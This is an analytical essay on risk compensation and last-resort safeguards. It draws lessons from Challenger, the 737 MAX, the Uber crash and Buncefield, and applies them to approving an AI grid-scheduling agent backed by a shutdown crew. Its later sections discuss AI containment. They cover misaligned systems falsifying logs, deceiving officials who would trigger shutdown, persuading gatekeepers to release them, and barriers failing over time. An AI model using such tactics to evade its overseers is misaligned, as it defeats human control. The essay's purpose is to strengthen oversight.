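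This is good evidence that the lamp opened up more dangerous seams, because people who knew the industry said so at the time, but only weak evidence that it made mining more dangerous. Deaths rose by 20 percent, so if output rose by more than that, there were fewer deaths per ton of coal than before. Nobody kept complete records of accidents. The lamp was also less reliable than many owners believed, since a strong draught could push the flame through its gauze, and miners sometimes opened it to get more light. Some of the deaths should therefore be attributed to false reassurance.

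The comparison with AI depends on what a regulator wants to know. Deaths per ton is a reasonable measure for someone interested in the price of coal, but a miner's family, or the residents in the grid case, would care about total deaths.

### Barriers that excuse one another

Containment, levees and lamps each led people to accept a hazard outside the safeguard. An organisation with several safeguards can also let each one weaken because the others exist. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes this argument about the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012). In April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well the rig was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing eleven people.

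The well was supposed to have four successive barriers:

1. Cement at the bottom would keep the oil and gas out. The engineers accepted a design with a higher chance of failure, partly because later checks would find a bad seal and a crew could repair it.
2. A pressure test would show whether the cement had sealed. The crew already believed that it had, so when the readings were wrong they accepted an explanation that made them harmless.
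3. Workers would watch for fluid coming up the well. With the test apparently passed, they carried out other jobs at the same time, which made the flow hard to measure.
4. A blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the seabed, would close the well. It depended on the crew noticing trouble early, and by then they had stopped expecting any.

The barriers were meant to provide defence in depth, but people had a reason to take less care with the cement because there were later barriers, and with everything else because they believed the cement had succeeded. Hopkins reconstructed these attitudes from testimony after the disaster, when it is easy to find a pattern, but his account is still persuasive because the people involved made each decision openly and explained it at the time.

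In the grid case, too, the testers might be less careful because they are relying on the crew, while the crew assumes that any system in service must have passed its tests.

### Sagan's case against simply adding guards

After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a facility less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his three reasons.

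An extra component can cause a failure that disables all the others. In Sagan's example, an aircraft engine catches fire and destroys the rest, which he assumes happens in 40 percent of engine failures. If each engine also had a 10 percent chance of failing (a figure made up here to keep the sums simple), a plane with one engine would crash 10 percent of the time, a plane with two 8.2 percent, and a plane with three 11.5 percent. So a second engine makes the plane slightly safer, but a third makes it more dangerous than a plane with one.

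A safety feature can itself cause an accident, as one did at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in October 1966. Engineers had fitted the reactor with pieces of zirconium to spread out molten fuel in an accident. According to the NRC's history, two of the pieces broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

Guards can also be a source of danger. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. A crew that can disconnect a data centre can also do it by mistake, or because someone bribed them.

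Sagan's second reason is shirking. Guards, unlike backup pumps, know about each other, and each may relax because somebody else is watching. The third is overcompensation, his name for risk compensation.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted the warning but questioned how much it proved. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that no public data show how strong any of these effects are, and that small changes in Sagan's assumptions reverse his result. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering it by 15 percent or 5 percent of its current value with each added guard. The table shows the results for all three versions, assuming that an attack succeeds only if every guard fails.

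| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each time | Bunn: minus 15 percent each time | Bunn: minus 5 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version is hard to believe at the bottom of the table, since six guards are surely better than none. Bunn also describes ways that a larger force can improve security. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so a larger force could make each of them more willing to stay. Having more guards also makes it possible to require two people for any critical task, which protects against a traitor.

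Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a security system using Sagan's three hypotheses, and the results supported two of them. But a simulation can only show that an argument is internally consistent. Bunn suggested a better test, in which researchers would measure how performance changes with the number of guards during the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already hold with harmless weapons. He warned that people try harder when they know they are being tested, so such exercises will tend to hide shirking. An unannounced shutdown drill in the grid case would partly avoid this.

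### The second O-ring

One of Sagan's examples of overcompensation is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed all seven astronauts. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint of the shuttle's booster rockets, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the first ring from sealing quickly enough.

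Four senior Thiokol managers at first agreed that the Challenger launch should wait. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* quotes an internal NASA record with the same reasoning, that if the first ring did not seal, "the secondary is in position and will". But the cold had stiffened both rings, so the same weather had disabled the backup the managers were counting on.

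This looks much like a decision to approve a risky AI system because a crew could cut the power. The managers had a specific warning and answered it by pointing to the last safeguard. A reviewer should be suspicious whenever someone answers a bad test result by citing a shutdown crew, because whatever caused the result may also affect the crew. For example, a system that deceived its testers may be able to deceive the people who decide when to call the crew.

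Others explain the decision to launch differently from Sagan. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision for years, concluded that the managers were following NASA's rules and believed the launch was safe. Sagan objects that this doesn't explain why nobody asked to wait a few hours for warmer weather. These explanations can all be partly true, and the second ring would have made it easier to give in to the schedule pressure.

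### Getting used to warning signs

Vaughan's own explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation slowly comes to accept something that breaks its safety standards because nothing terrible has happened yet. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it first did, engineers analysed the damage, decided the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly. That decision became a precedent. Later damage seemed to confirm the analysis, so people stopped treating damage as a warning.

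It happened again with pieces of foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. One of them fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Vaughan recounts that a few days after the accident, NASA's shuttle manager held up a similar piece and doubted that foam was the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

This differs from risk compensation because nobody has to add a safeguard or decide to take more risk. But a last line of defence could make it easier for staff to let each small fault pass, because they can tell themselves that the crew is there.

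A quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose one AI agent has a fault that requires the crew to step in once every five years on average, and another has one that requires it once every fifty years. The first has a 67 percent chance of getting through two years without trouble, and the second has a 96 percent chance. Two quiet years therefore do little to distinguish them, even though the first is ten times as dangerous. A reviewer also can't learn from those years whether the crew would have succeeded if it had been needed.

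*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are already at risk of this. It looks for four conditions that earlier disasters shared. Under pressure to produce, people who want to slow down have to prove their case. People treat past success as proof of safety. Information about problems doesn't reach those who could act on it. Outside overseers come to depend on the companies they oversee, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX airliner.

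They find a version of each in AI. Companies compete to release models quickly, and when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, it becomes harder to demand stricter tests for the next one. Safety researchers have quit several companies, complaining that products came before safety. The companies mostly write, run and enforce their own safety policies, partly because the expertise needed to judge the most advanced systems comes from building them.

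The paper's main weakness, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, is that all of this is consistent with both normalisation and companies learning as they go, and proof would come only after a disaster. Its three case studies are all disasters, so they can't show how often organisations drift in this way and come to no harm. AI companies also talk about these dangers much more than NASA or Boeing did, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

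They do propose a useful test of whether a company is learning or drifting. Changes to its safety policy should follow new evidence about safety if it is learning, and events such as a rival's release if it is drifting. A regulator could apply this to a single approval by asking what the company had learned just before it requested the change. The grid company would struggle to answer, because it wants to shorten its testing but has no new results.

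### Who chose the risk and who bore it

The cases differ in how much they can tell a regulator about AI.

| Safeguard | Who accepted more hazard | Who bore it | Did total harm still fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor containment | Power companies and the AEC | People living nearby, and taxpayers | Probably, but there were too few accidents to measure it |
| Levees | Developers, councils and home buyers | Residents, and taxpayers who fund flood relief | It depends on how much people build |
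| Miners' safety lamp | Mine owners | Miners | Recorded deaths rose, but perhaps not deaths per ton |
| Deepwater Horizon's barriers | The oil company and its contractors | The rig's crew and people along the coast | One disaster can't show this |
| Challenger's second O-ring | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | The astronauts | One disaster can't show this |

The last two rows are the easiest to remember, but they are the weakest evidence of how often organisations compensate. Investigators studied those decisions because they ended in disaster. Nobody holds an inquiry into the launches and wells where a backup made people careless but nothing went wrong, or where the backup worked. The two cases are good evidence of how a group of competent people can talk themselves into relying on a last safeguard. Containment and levees are better evidence of what usually happens, and in those cases organisations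 offset part of the protection, sometimes a large part.

In most of the cases in the table, the people who accepted the hazard were not the ones most exposed to it. This is moral hazard as well as risk compensation, which is a reason to expect larger offsets than among drivers. Nuclear companies were also protected by the government, which from 1957 promised up to $500 million for accident claims on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. The grid company is similarly protected by the contract that caps its liability at one year's fees.

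Reactor licensing is the closest match to approving an AI system, because a company asked a regulator for a specific concession and named a physical barrier as the reason. But the Atomic Energy Commission had an easier task than an AI regulator would. Its engineers could calculate how much pressure a concrete shell would withstand, and they didn't have to consider whether molten fuel would search for weaknesses in the barrier, as an AI system might. They still overestimated the barrier for years. An AI regulator has less basis for calculating whether a safeguard will hold, and the system may change faster than a power station does.

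The growth in reactor size has a direct parallel in the grid case. The company wants permission to replace the AI model inside its agent without a new approval. The agent would become more powerful while the substation crews meant to contain it stayed the same, much as reactors grew while their containment buildings changed little. Of the five concessions, this one could do the most to make the regulator's original judgement out of date.

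The concessions also differ in how easily the regulator could reverse them. If the crews failed to stop the agent in a drill, the regulator could bring back human approval of large instructions within days, provided people were still available to do it. Once the company has moved its human schedulers to other jobs, the region will depend on the agent much as the towns near a reactor depended on its containment. If the regulator then discovers that the safeguard is weak, it will have few good options.

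## Deciding how far to count on a human operator as the last barrier

A substation crew, unlike a containment building, protects people only if someone notices the problem, decides to act, and does the right thing in time. Designers of aircraft, cars and fuel depots have long relied on such responses. Three well-documented cases show what those designers overlooked, and the chemical industry has a method for quantifying how reliable a human response is.

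### Boeing's assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. Two sensors measured the angle, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS.

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse rating brings stricter requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below the worst. After two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined this rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to the report, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it with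 their ordinary controls. If it continued, Boeing relied on the pilots as the last line of defence, expecting them to follow an existing procedure and flip two switches that disconnect the tail's motor.

In their final report on the first crash, also published in 2019, Indonesian investigators linked the rating to the reliance on a single sensor. They found that this reliance had seemed appropriate and had met every certification requirement because of the mistaken assumptions about the crew. The design therefore received safety credit for a false belief about pilots, without anyone having to request it.

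Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the real flights therefore had to deal with several problems at once, instead of the one clear problem in the simulator.

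On the first of those flights, in October 2018, a Lion Air crew used the switches, turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, then switched it off for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The next crew to fly the same plane countered more than twenty nose-down commands over six minutes before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did use the switches, but the plane was still badly out of balance. The flight data suggest the motor was on again shortly before the crash, which killed 157 people.

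The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so other manufacturers may have made the same mistake. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said in a statement quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation that neither crew had behaved as Boeing and the FAA expected. The NTSB wanted the FAA to develop proper methods for checking such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had pointed out in 2002 that nobody had a way to estimate how likely people were to make errors when using a particular design.

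Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would have coped, but they show that a test of a human response is of little use if it leaves out the confusion a real failure would cause. Repeating such a test doesn't help. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development, had pilots assess it in a simulator again, and left the rating unchanged. The grid company could make the same mistake if it repeats an easy shutdown drill each time it replaces the AI model.

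### The protections Uber removed

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists several other protections that might have prevented the crash, and Uber had weakened most of them.

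| Protection | On the night of the crash | Uber's reason | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Off whenever Uber's system was driving | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands | On, after Uber changed its radar frequency |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Delayed for one second, then limited to a gradual slowdown if a crash was unavoidable | False alarms might make the car brake violently | No delay, and hard braking even if it would only soften the impact |
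| A second person in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | A new tablet made it easier for one person to record events, and Uber could run more cars | Restored |
| Supervision of operators | Managers occasionally checked video, usually after a complaint | None given | Real-time monitoring of attention |

Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It repeatedly reclassified her, each time discarding the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised an emergency and began the one-second delay. It didn't alert the operator during the delay, because Uber had designed it to rely on her having already seen the danger. The NTSB calls the operator the "primary countermeasure" in such an emergency.

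Volvo later simulated how its own braking system would have responded, using 20 versions of the woman's path. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate test on a closed course, the car could also avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. This operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and on her last trip she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and called long distraction a typical effect of working with automation that rarely fails. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people in each car.

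Uber had a practical reason for most of these changes, so the crash doesn't prove that having an operator made the company bolder. But the changes were acceptable only if somebody was always watching, and Uber then made that less likely by removing the second person. A state regulator might have spotted this, but Arizona did not review the safety of companies' plans before letting them test on public roads.

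### Buncefield and the alarms that became routine

Unlike Uber's operator, who had little to do for long periods, the supervisors at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London had too much to do. Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed there for more than twenty minutes before the vapour exploded. The blast injured over 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days.

The tank had a gauge with three alarms set at successively higher levels. An independent switch above them was supposed to stop the flow automatically. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators of major industrial hazards, found that supervisors relied on the gauge's alarms to control filling. They sometimes let the petrol rise past the second alarm, and occasionally past the third, because storage space was short. The alarms had become a routine part of filling a tank, so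 when the gauge stuck that night and no alarm sounded, nobody realised anything was wrong.

The independent switch failed too. It needed a padlock to hold a test lever in the working position, but the firm that installed it thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and left it off. The Competent Authority says that the switch gave "a false sense of security". The gauge had stuck 14 times in about three months, which made the staff more dependent on a switch that was itself unreliable and so left them more dependent on the gauge. Hopkins found a similar pattern on the Deepwater Horizon, where people treated each barrier as a reason to be less careful with the others.

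The control-room screen also had a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the valves on every tank. Nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors didn't know this, though a single test would have revealed it.

It would be unfair to blame all this on complacency. The depot was handling four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, and supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in a week. They couldn't see the flow rate in two of the three pipelines. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. The courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). By the time of the sentencing in 2010, the industry had decided not to rely on a person as the last barrier. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage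 sites* (2009) had made fully automatic overfill protection the benchmark for large petrol tanks.

### How process industries put a number on a person

Chemical and fuel companies often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether they have enough safeguards. They estimate how often something will start to go wrong, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard will fail when needed. Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without protection. If the operator misses one alarm in ten and an automatic valve fails one time in a hundred, the tank should overflow once every 1,000 years. If the valve doesn't work at all, that becomes once every ten years. If the alarm is also stuck, the operator can't respond, and the tank overflows every year.

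Analysts usually assign a human response a failure probability of 0.1. In *LOPA and Human Reliability*, Bridges and Clark (2011) put the figure at about 0.05 if all the factors that affect the person's performance are ideal, and say that analysts would normally round this up to 0.1. Some companies give no credit for a human response. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for deciding whether 0.1 is justified for a particular alarm response. The tool does not cover lower probabilities.

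The person has to meet several conditions to earn even that much:

- **Time.** The person must be able to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it before the harm becomes unavoidable. Somebody must check this on site, since some large valves take several people more than an hour to close.
- **Independence.** Whatever caused the problem must not also disable the response. If one member of a team made the original mistake, Bridges and Clark would not normally count anyone else on that team as a safeguard, including the supervisor, because colleagues trust each other too much.
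- **Practice and proof.** There must be a written procedure, training and regular practice, with records of the results. If a company uses its own drills as proof, everyone who might have to respond should take part about once a year.

Bridges and Clark treat failure as certain if the procedure leaves out the necessary step or staff don't practise it often enough. Fatigue can multiply the error rate by up to twenty, which would raise the rate of 0.05 under ideal conditions to 1, or certain failure.

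The 0.1 figure is a cautious convention for people responding to a clear alarm in a plant they know well. Nobody has the operating history to measure how people respond to a misbehaving AI system, so a reviewer should treat 0.1 as the best value a well-run crew could achieve.

### Scoring the crews in the grid case

The grid company's claim would look reasonable in this kind of analysis. If the agent develops a dangerous fault once in ten years and the crews fail one time in ten, the region should have a blackout from this cause once in a century. To check the claim, suppose that a fault causes a blackout two hours after the first bad instruction.

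The crews don't meet the time condition. Suppose the agent sends one bad instruction every five minutes, and each is too small to set off an alarm in the control room. Under the company's plan, staff would check one instruction in fifty, so they would take about four hours on average to find the first bad one. Disconnecting the power lines and waiting for the generators to run out of fuel would add two days. A larger fault would be easier to notice, but waiting for the generators would still make the response far too slow.

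They aren't independent of the agent either, because their work orders come from software that uses the agent's schedule. This matters even more if the agent is misaligned. In Colgan and colleagues' cybersecurity example, the AI system gives its operators falsified logs, so their monitoring finds nothing wrong. A physical hazard such as petrol can't deceive the people monitoring it. Multiplying failure probabilities makes sense only if the failures are separate accidents, but an adversarial system would try to cause them all at once.

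The company has no drill results, so the crews don't meet the third condition. A strict analyst would give them no credit, which means using a failure probability of 1. The planned power cut might still work occasionally, but it shouldn't count towards an approval.

A better arrangement could justify the credit. Control room staff could have a switch that blocks the agent's instructions and an alarm that uses the power stations' own meters. They would need to stop the agent well within two hours in unannounced drills, some with false readings and several alarms at once. Each power station could also automatically reject instructions outside fixed limits. The table compares these options using invented figures and considers only accidental faults.

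| Arrangement | Dangerous faults | Chance that people fail | Chance that automatic limits fail | Blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's claim for its crews | Once in 10 years | 0.1 | No limits | Once in 100 years |
| The planned power cut, with no credit | Once in 10 years | 1 | No limits | Once in 10 years |
| Tested blocking switch | Once in 10 years | 0.1 | No limits | Once in 100 years |
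| Tested blocking switch, after less testing triples the faults | Three in 10 years | 0.1 | No limits | Once in 33 years |
| Tested blocking switch and automatic limits | Once in 10 years | 0.1 | 0.1 | Once in 1,000 years |

Human schedulers should keep approving large instructions even if the regulator accepts the blocking switch, because approval comes before a bad instruction takes effect and the schedulers practise it every day. The company might argue that the switch makes approval unnecessary. The independence rule gives this some support, because the same team would be doing both jobs and a reviewer therefore shouldn't multiply 0.1 by 0.1. If the company wants a second safeguard that deserves separate credit, it should install the automatic limits.

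### Green's case against human-oversight rules

The analysis above assumes that a reviewer won't rely on a human check that doesn't work. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that this holds for governments. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used for decisions such as sentencing and welfare.

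Green argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell which is which. He then argues that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a questionable system because a person has the final say, and if the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

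*State v. Loomis* (2016) fits the second step. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score whose workings were secret, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The judge's freedom to disregard the score helped make its use acceptable. But the court also required written warnings about the score's limitations, and we can't tell from one ruling what it would have decided without a judge in the process.

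One reply to Green is that many policies fail because they don't specify the person's role. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people can have quite different roles, such as correcting errors, protecting someone's dignity or taking responsibility, and that the law should specify the role and give them what they need to perform it. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. It also raises the question of what the grid company's crew is for, because a crew meant to reassure the public would need different equipment from one meant to stop the agent.

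The first step of his argument also has exceptions. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff were experienced and had other information about each family. The grid company's schedulers could be in a similar position, but a substation crew would know only what somebody told them over the phone.

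Newer evidence is less encouraging. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul et al., 2024). Nobody was trying to deceive them, so their task was easier than overseeing a misaligned AI system might be.

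### Does the promise of a human check make people accept more risk?

Green's second step matters more for an approval, but it has much less experimental support. Few studies have tested whether promising a human check leads people to accept a riskier system, and the closest ones don't involve regulators or dangerous AI.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' test scores and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. They were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even only slightly, and being allowed larger adjustments hardly affected their choice.

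If regulators respond in the same way, a nearly useless switch could gain almost as much acceptance as a good one. It is far from certain that they would, because the algorithm in the experiment was better than the participants, so accepting it was usually right, and a bad forecast cost them only a little money.

Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman came closer to testing legitimacy in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), where they asked people to judge descriptions of companies' automated decisions. Offering an appeal could make a decision with a bad outcome seem more legitimate, whereas notices and impact assessments generally made no difference. Offering an appeal usually means promising that somebody will review the decision, so this finding gives Green some support. But the participants were judging decisions that companies had already made, not choosing how much risk to allow.

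Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether having a shutdown crew reassures reviewers. They could give experienced reviewers the same application for permission to run an AI system, mention a shutdown crew in only some copies, and compare how much testing the reviewers demand. Another version could say that the crew had failed its last drill. If reviewers who read that version still asked for less testing than those whose copies mentioned no crew, the crew's mere presence would be reassuring them.

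## Judging whether containment can stand in for alignment

Suppose the grid company replaces its planned power cut with a blocking switch that passes every drill. It still wants to shorten alignment testing from six months to six weeks, because it thinks a system's goals need less checking if people can stop the system. AI researchers have debated a version of this idea for about fifteen years, though most of them were thinking of sealed computers.

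### From sealed computers to substations

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied an Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought it would be safer than an AI that could act freely. They wanted physical barriers around every Oracle but concluded that these would not be enough.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also considers other limits. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists stunting, which restricts a system's abilities or information, and tripwires, which shut it down if it crosses a set boundary. *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, presents Bostrom as concluding that only choosing the system's motives has a chance of preventing a takeover.

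Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, became more pessimistic about containment. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from very advanced AI while people benefited from it. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he judged that containment was unlikely to work on powerful systems. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a truly leakproof system would be "impossible, or at least pointless". A survey of the field, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), also reports that containment is not considered an ideal long-term solution.

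These writers were mostly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Most approvals concern much weaker systems, so a reviewer has to check how much each argument depends on extreme intelligence.

The science writer Brian Clegg complained in a review of Bostrom's book that it neglected simpler measures, such as shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. He had a point, because sealing an AI in is different from stopping one that is already acting in the world. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses "confinement" only for measures built into the AI system, such as a metal box that blocks its radio signals, and "containment" for those measures plus measures in the rest of the world. A substation crew is containment in this wider sense, so some objections to sealed boxes don't apply to it.

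### Useful systems need influence

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that a dozen metres of concrete would contain any computer, as long as nobody went near it. They call such an AI "safe but useless". Developers want new medicines and machines from AI, and every invention that people build lets the system affect the world. Even if the AI can talk only to one person, Alice, it acts on the world through her when she builds its designs without fully understanding them.

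Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes the difficulty of containing an AI as finding a channel that carries important information but that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators. A channel that reported only whether certain theorems have proofs would be fairly safe, but nobody knows how to save the world with that information.

This argument is convincing for inventions that nobody can check. It is much weaker for narrow jobs such as scheduling power. Engineers can simulate a schedule before anyone follows it, and a regulator doesn't need the grid agent to save the world. Many useful systems fall between a completely isolated computer and one that designs technology beyond human understanding.

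The argument also changes when the barrier is a crew that can shut the agent down. Because the crew doesn't restrict the agent on an ordinary day, the agent stays as useful as before, but the crew doesn't prevent any harm until somebody calls it.

Alice's position is closer to that of the people who build and repair things on an AI system's instructions. They can refuse the work, but they can sensibly decide when to refuse only if they understand what it is for. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) gives the example of robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. Once soldiers trust the robots enough to fire without checking, arming the robots would remove only a formality. A rule that keeps people in physical jobs could likewise leave them carrying out an AI system's instructions without exercising their own judgement.

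### Persuading the people at the barrier

Yudkowsky once bet that, playing a boxed AI in a private chat, he could persuade the person playing its gatekeeper to let him out. He stood to win $20 and lose nothing. The gatekeeper let him out and paid. Gatekeepers have won other such games, so the result shows that persuasion can work but is weak evidence of how often it would. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their case on it, because Alice could do harm without anyone manipulating her.

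In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND argue that persuasion is an uncertain method for an AI system, partly because a failed attempt could expose the system. They suggest requiring several people to approve a sensitive action. This helps when the action would give the system something, such as a password, but it can make things worse when the action is shutting the system down.

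Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of deceiving any one official, and the officials make up their minds independently.

| Rule | Whom the system must deceive | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three officials must all agree to give it new access | All three | 0.1% |
| Three officials must all agree to shut it down | Any one of them | 27% |
| Any one of three officials can shut it down | All three | 0.1% |

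If all three officials rely on the same falsified report, the chance is closer to 10 percent whatever the rule. Letting any one of them stop the system also means more mistaken shutdowns, which would be harmful for a power grid. Even so, an applicant shouldn't present a long list of required signatures as extra protection if those signatures are needed to stop the agent.

Persuasion is in some ways a smaller threat when containment relies on human-run infrastructure than when it relies on a sealed computer. One mistake by a gatekeeper could release a copy that nobody can recall, whereas an AI that depends on repair workers needs their help for years. A substation crew also has no reason to talk to the AI. However, technicians already replace servers for ordinary wages without asking what the servers are running, so nobody would need to persuade them unless they learned that something was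 wrong and enough of them refused to continue. Avoiding a power cut also requires only that the crew do nothing, which is usually easier to arrange than active help.

### Whether any barrier can keep up

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that strict containment is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

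No checker can always tell whether a program would harm people, because such a checker could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If we add an instruction to do something harmful as soon as a program finishes, the combined program does harm only if the original one stops. Checking the combined program for harm would therefore tell us whether the original stops.

The proof is less alarming than the paper's title. *On Controllability of AI* points out that it rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. A cautious checker could still refuse every program it couldn't verify as safe, which would block some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through. A power station that rejects instructions outside fixed limits doesn't have to predict anything about the agent, and neither does a crew that disconnects a data centre whenever an official tells it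 to. The proof doesn't address the practical problem of whether the official will recognise the danger in time.

A simpler worry is that the barrier stays the same while the system behind it improves. Summarizing Bostrom's chapter for IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, John Danaher stresses that developers would have to put limits in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain. This worry is serious for software barriers because a more capable system can find flaws that their builders missed. AI agents had already broken out of their intended limits by 2026.

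Greater intelligence doesn't directly help an AI system turn a handle, so a physical barrier weakens mostly because things around it change: the data centre adds generators, the operator copies the system to other sites, or robots learn to do the crew's work, which could happen within ten years or never. An inspector can see most of these changes. This is an advantage over software barriers, where the first sign of a hidden flaw may be an escape.

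### What happens when the barrier gives way

Containment does not change a misaligned system's goals, so the system could exploit even an hour-long gap in the barrier, whereas an aligned system would have no reason to. The barrier must therefore hold for as long as the system runs. If it has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once is about 10 percent over ten years and about 40 percent over fifty.

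This objection applies to a substation crew as much as to a sealed computer. Suppose the crew stops the grid agent after a run of bad schedules. The company still has an agent with the same fault, and only the schedules to work from in finding out why the fault appeared. If it has already reassigned its human schedulers, it will be in a hurry to switch the agent back on.

People may also remove a barrier that works. Sotala points out that containment assumes the builders want to keep their system contained, and gives several reasons they might not. A company may release its system to keep up with competitors. Others may come to believe that the system is safe, or that confining it is wrong. A person close to death, or a country losing a war, might release a dangerous system because it offered some chance of survival. Companies already give software a lot of freedom where mistakes are expensive.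 A fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the company $440 million in 2012.

In the grid case, officials could face a milder kind of desperation. During a heatwave, with little spare power and few trained schedulers, they might leave a suspicious agent running because they feared an immediate blackout more than the agent.

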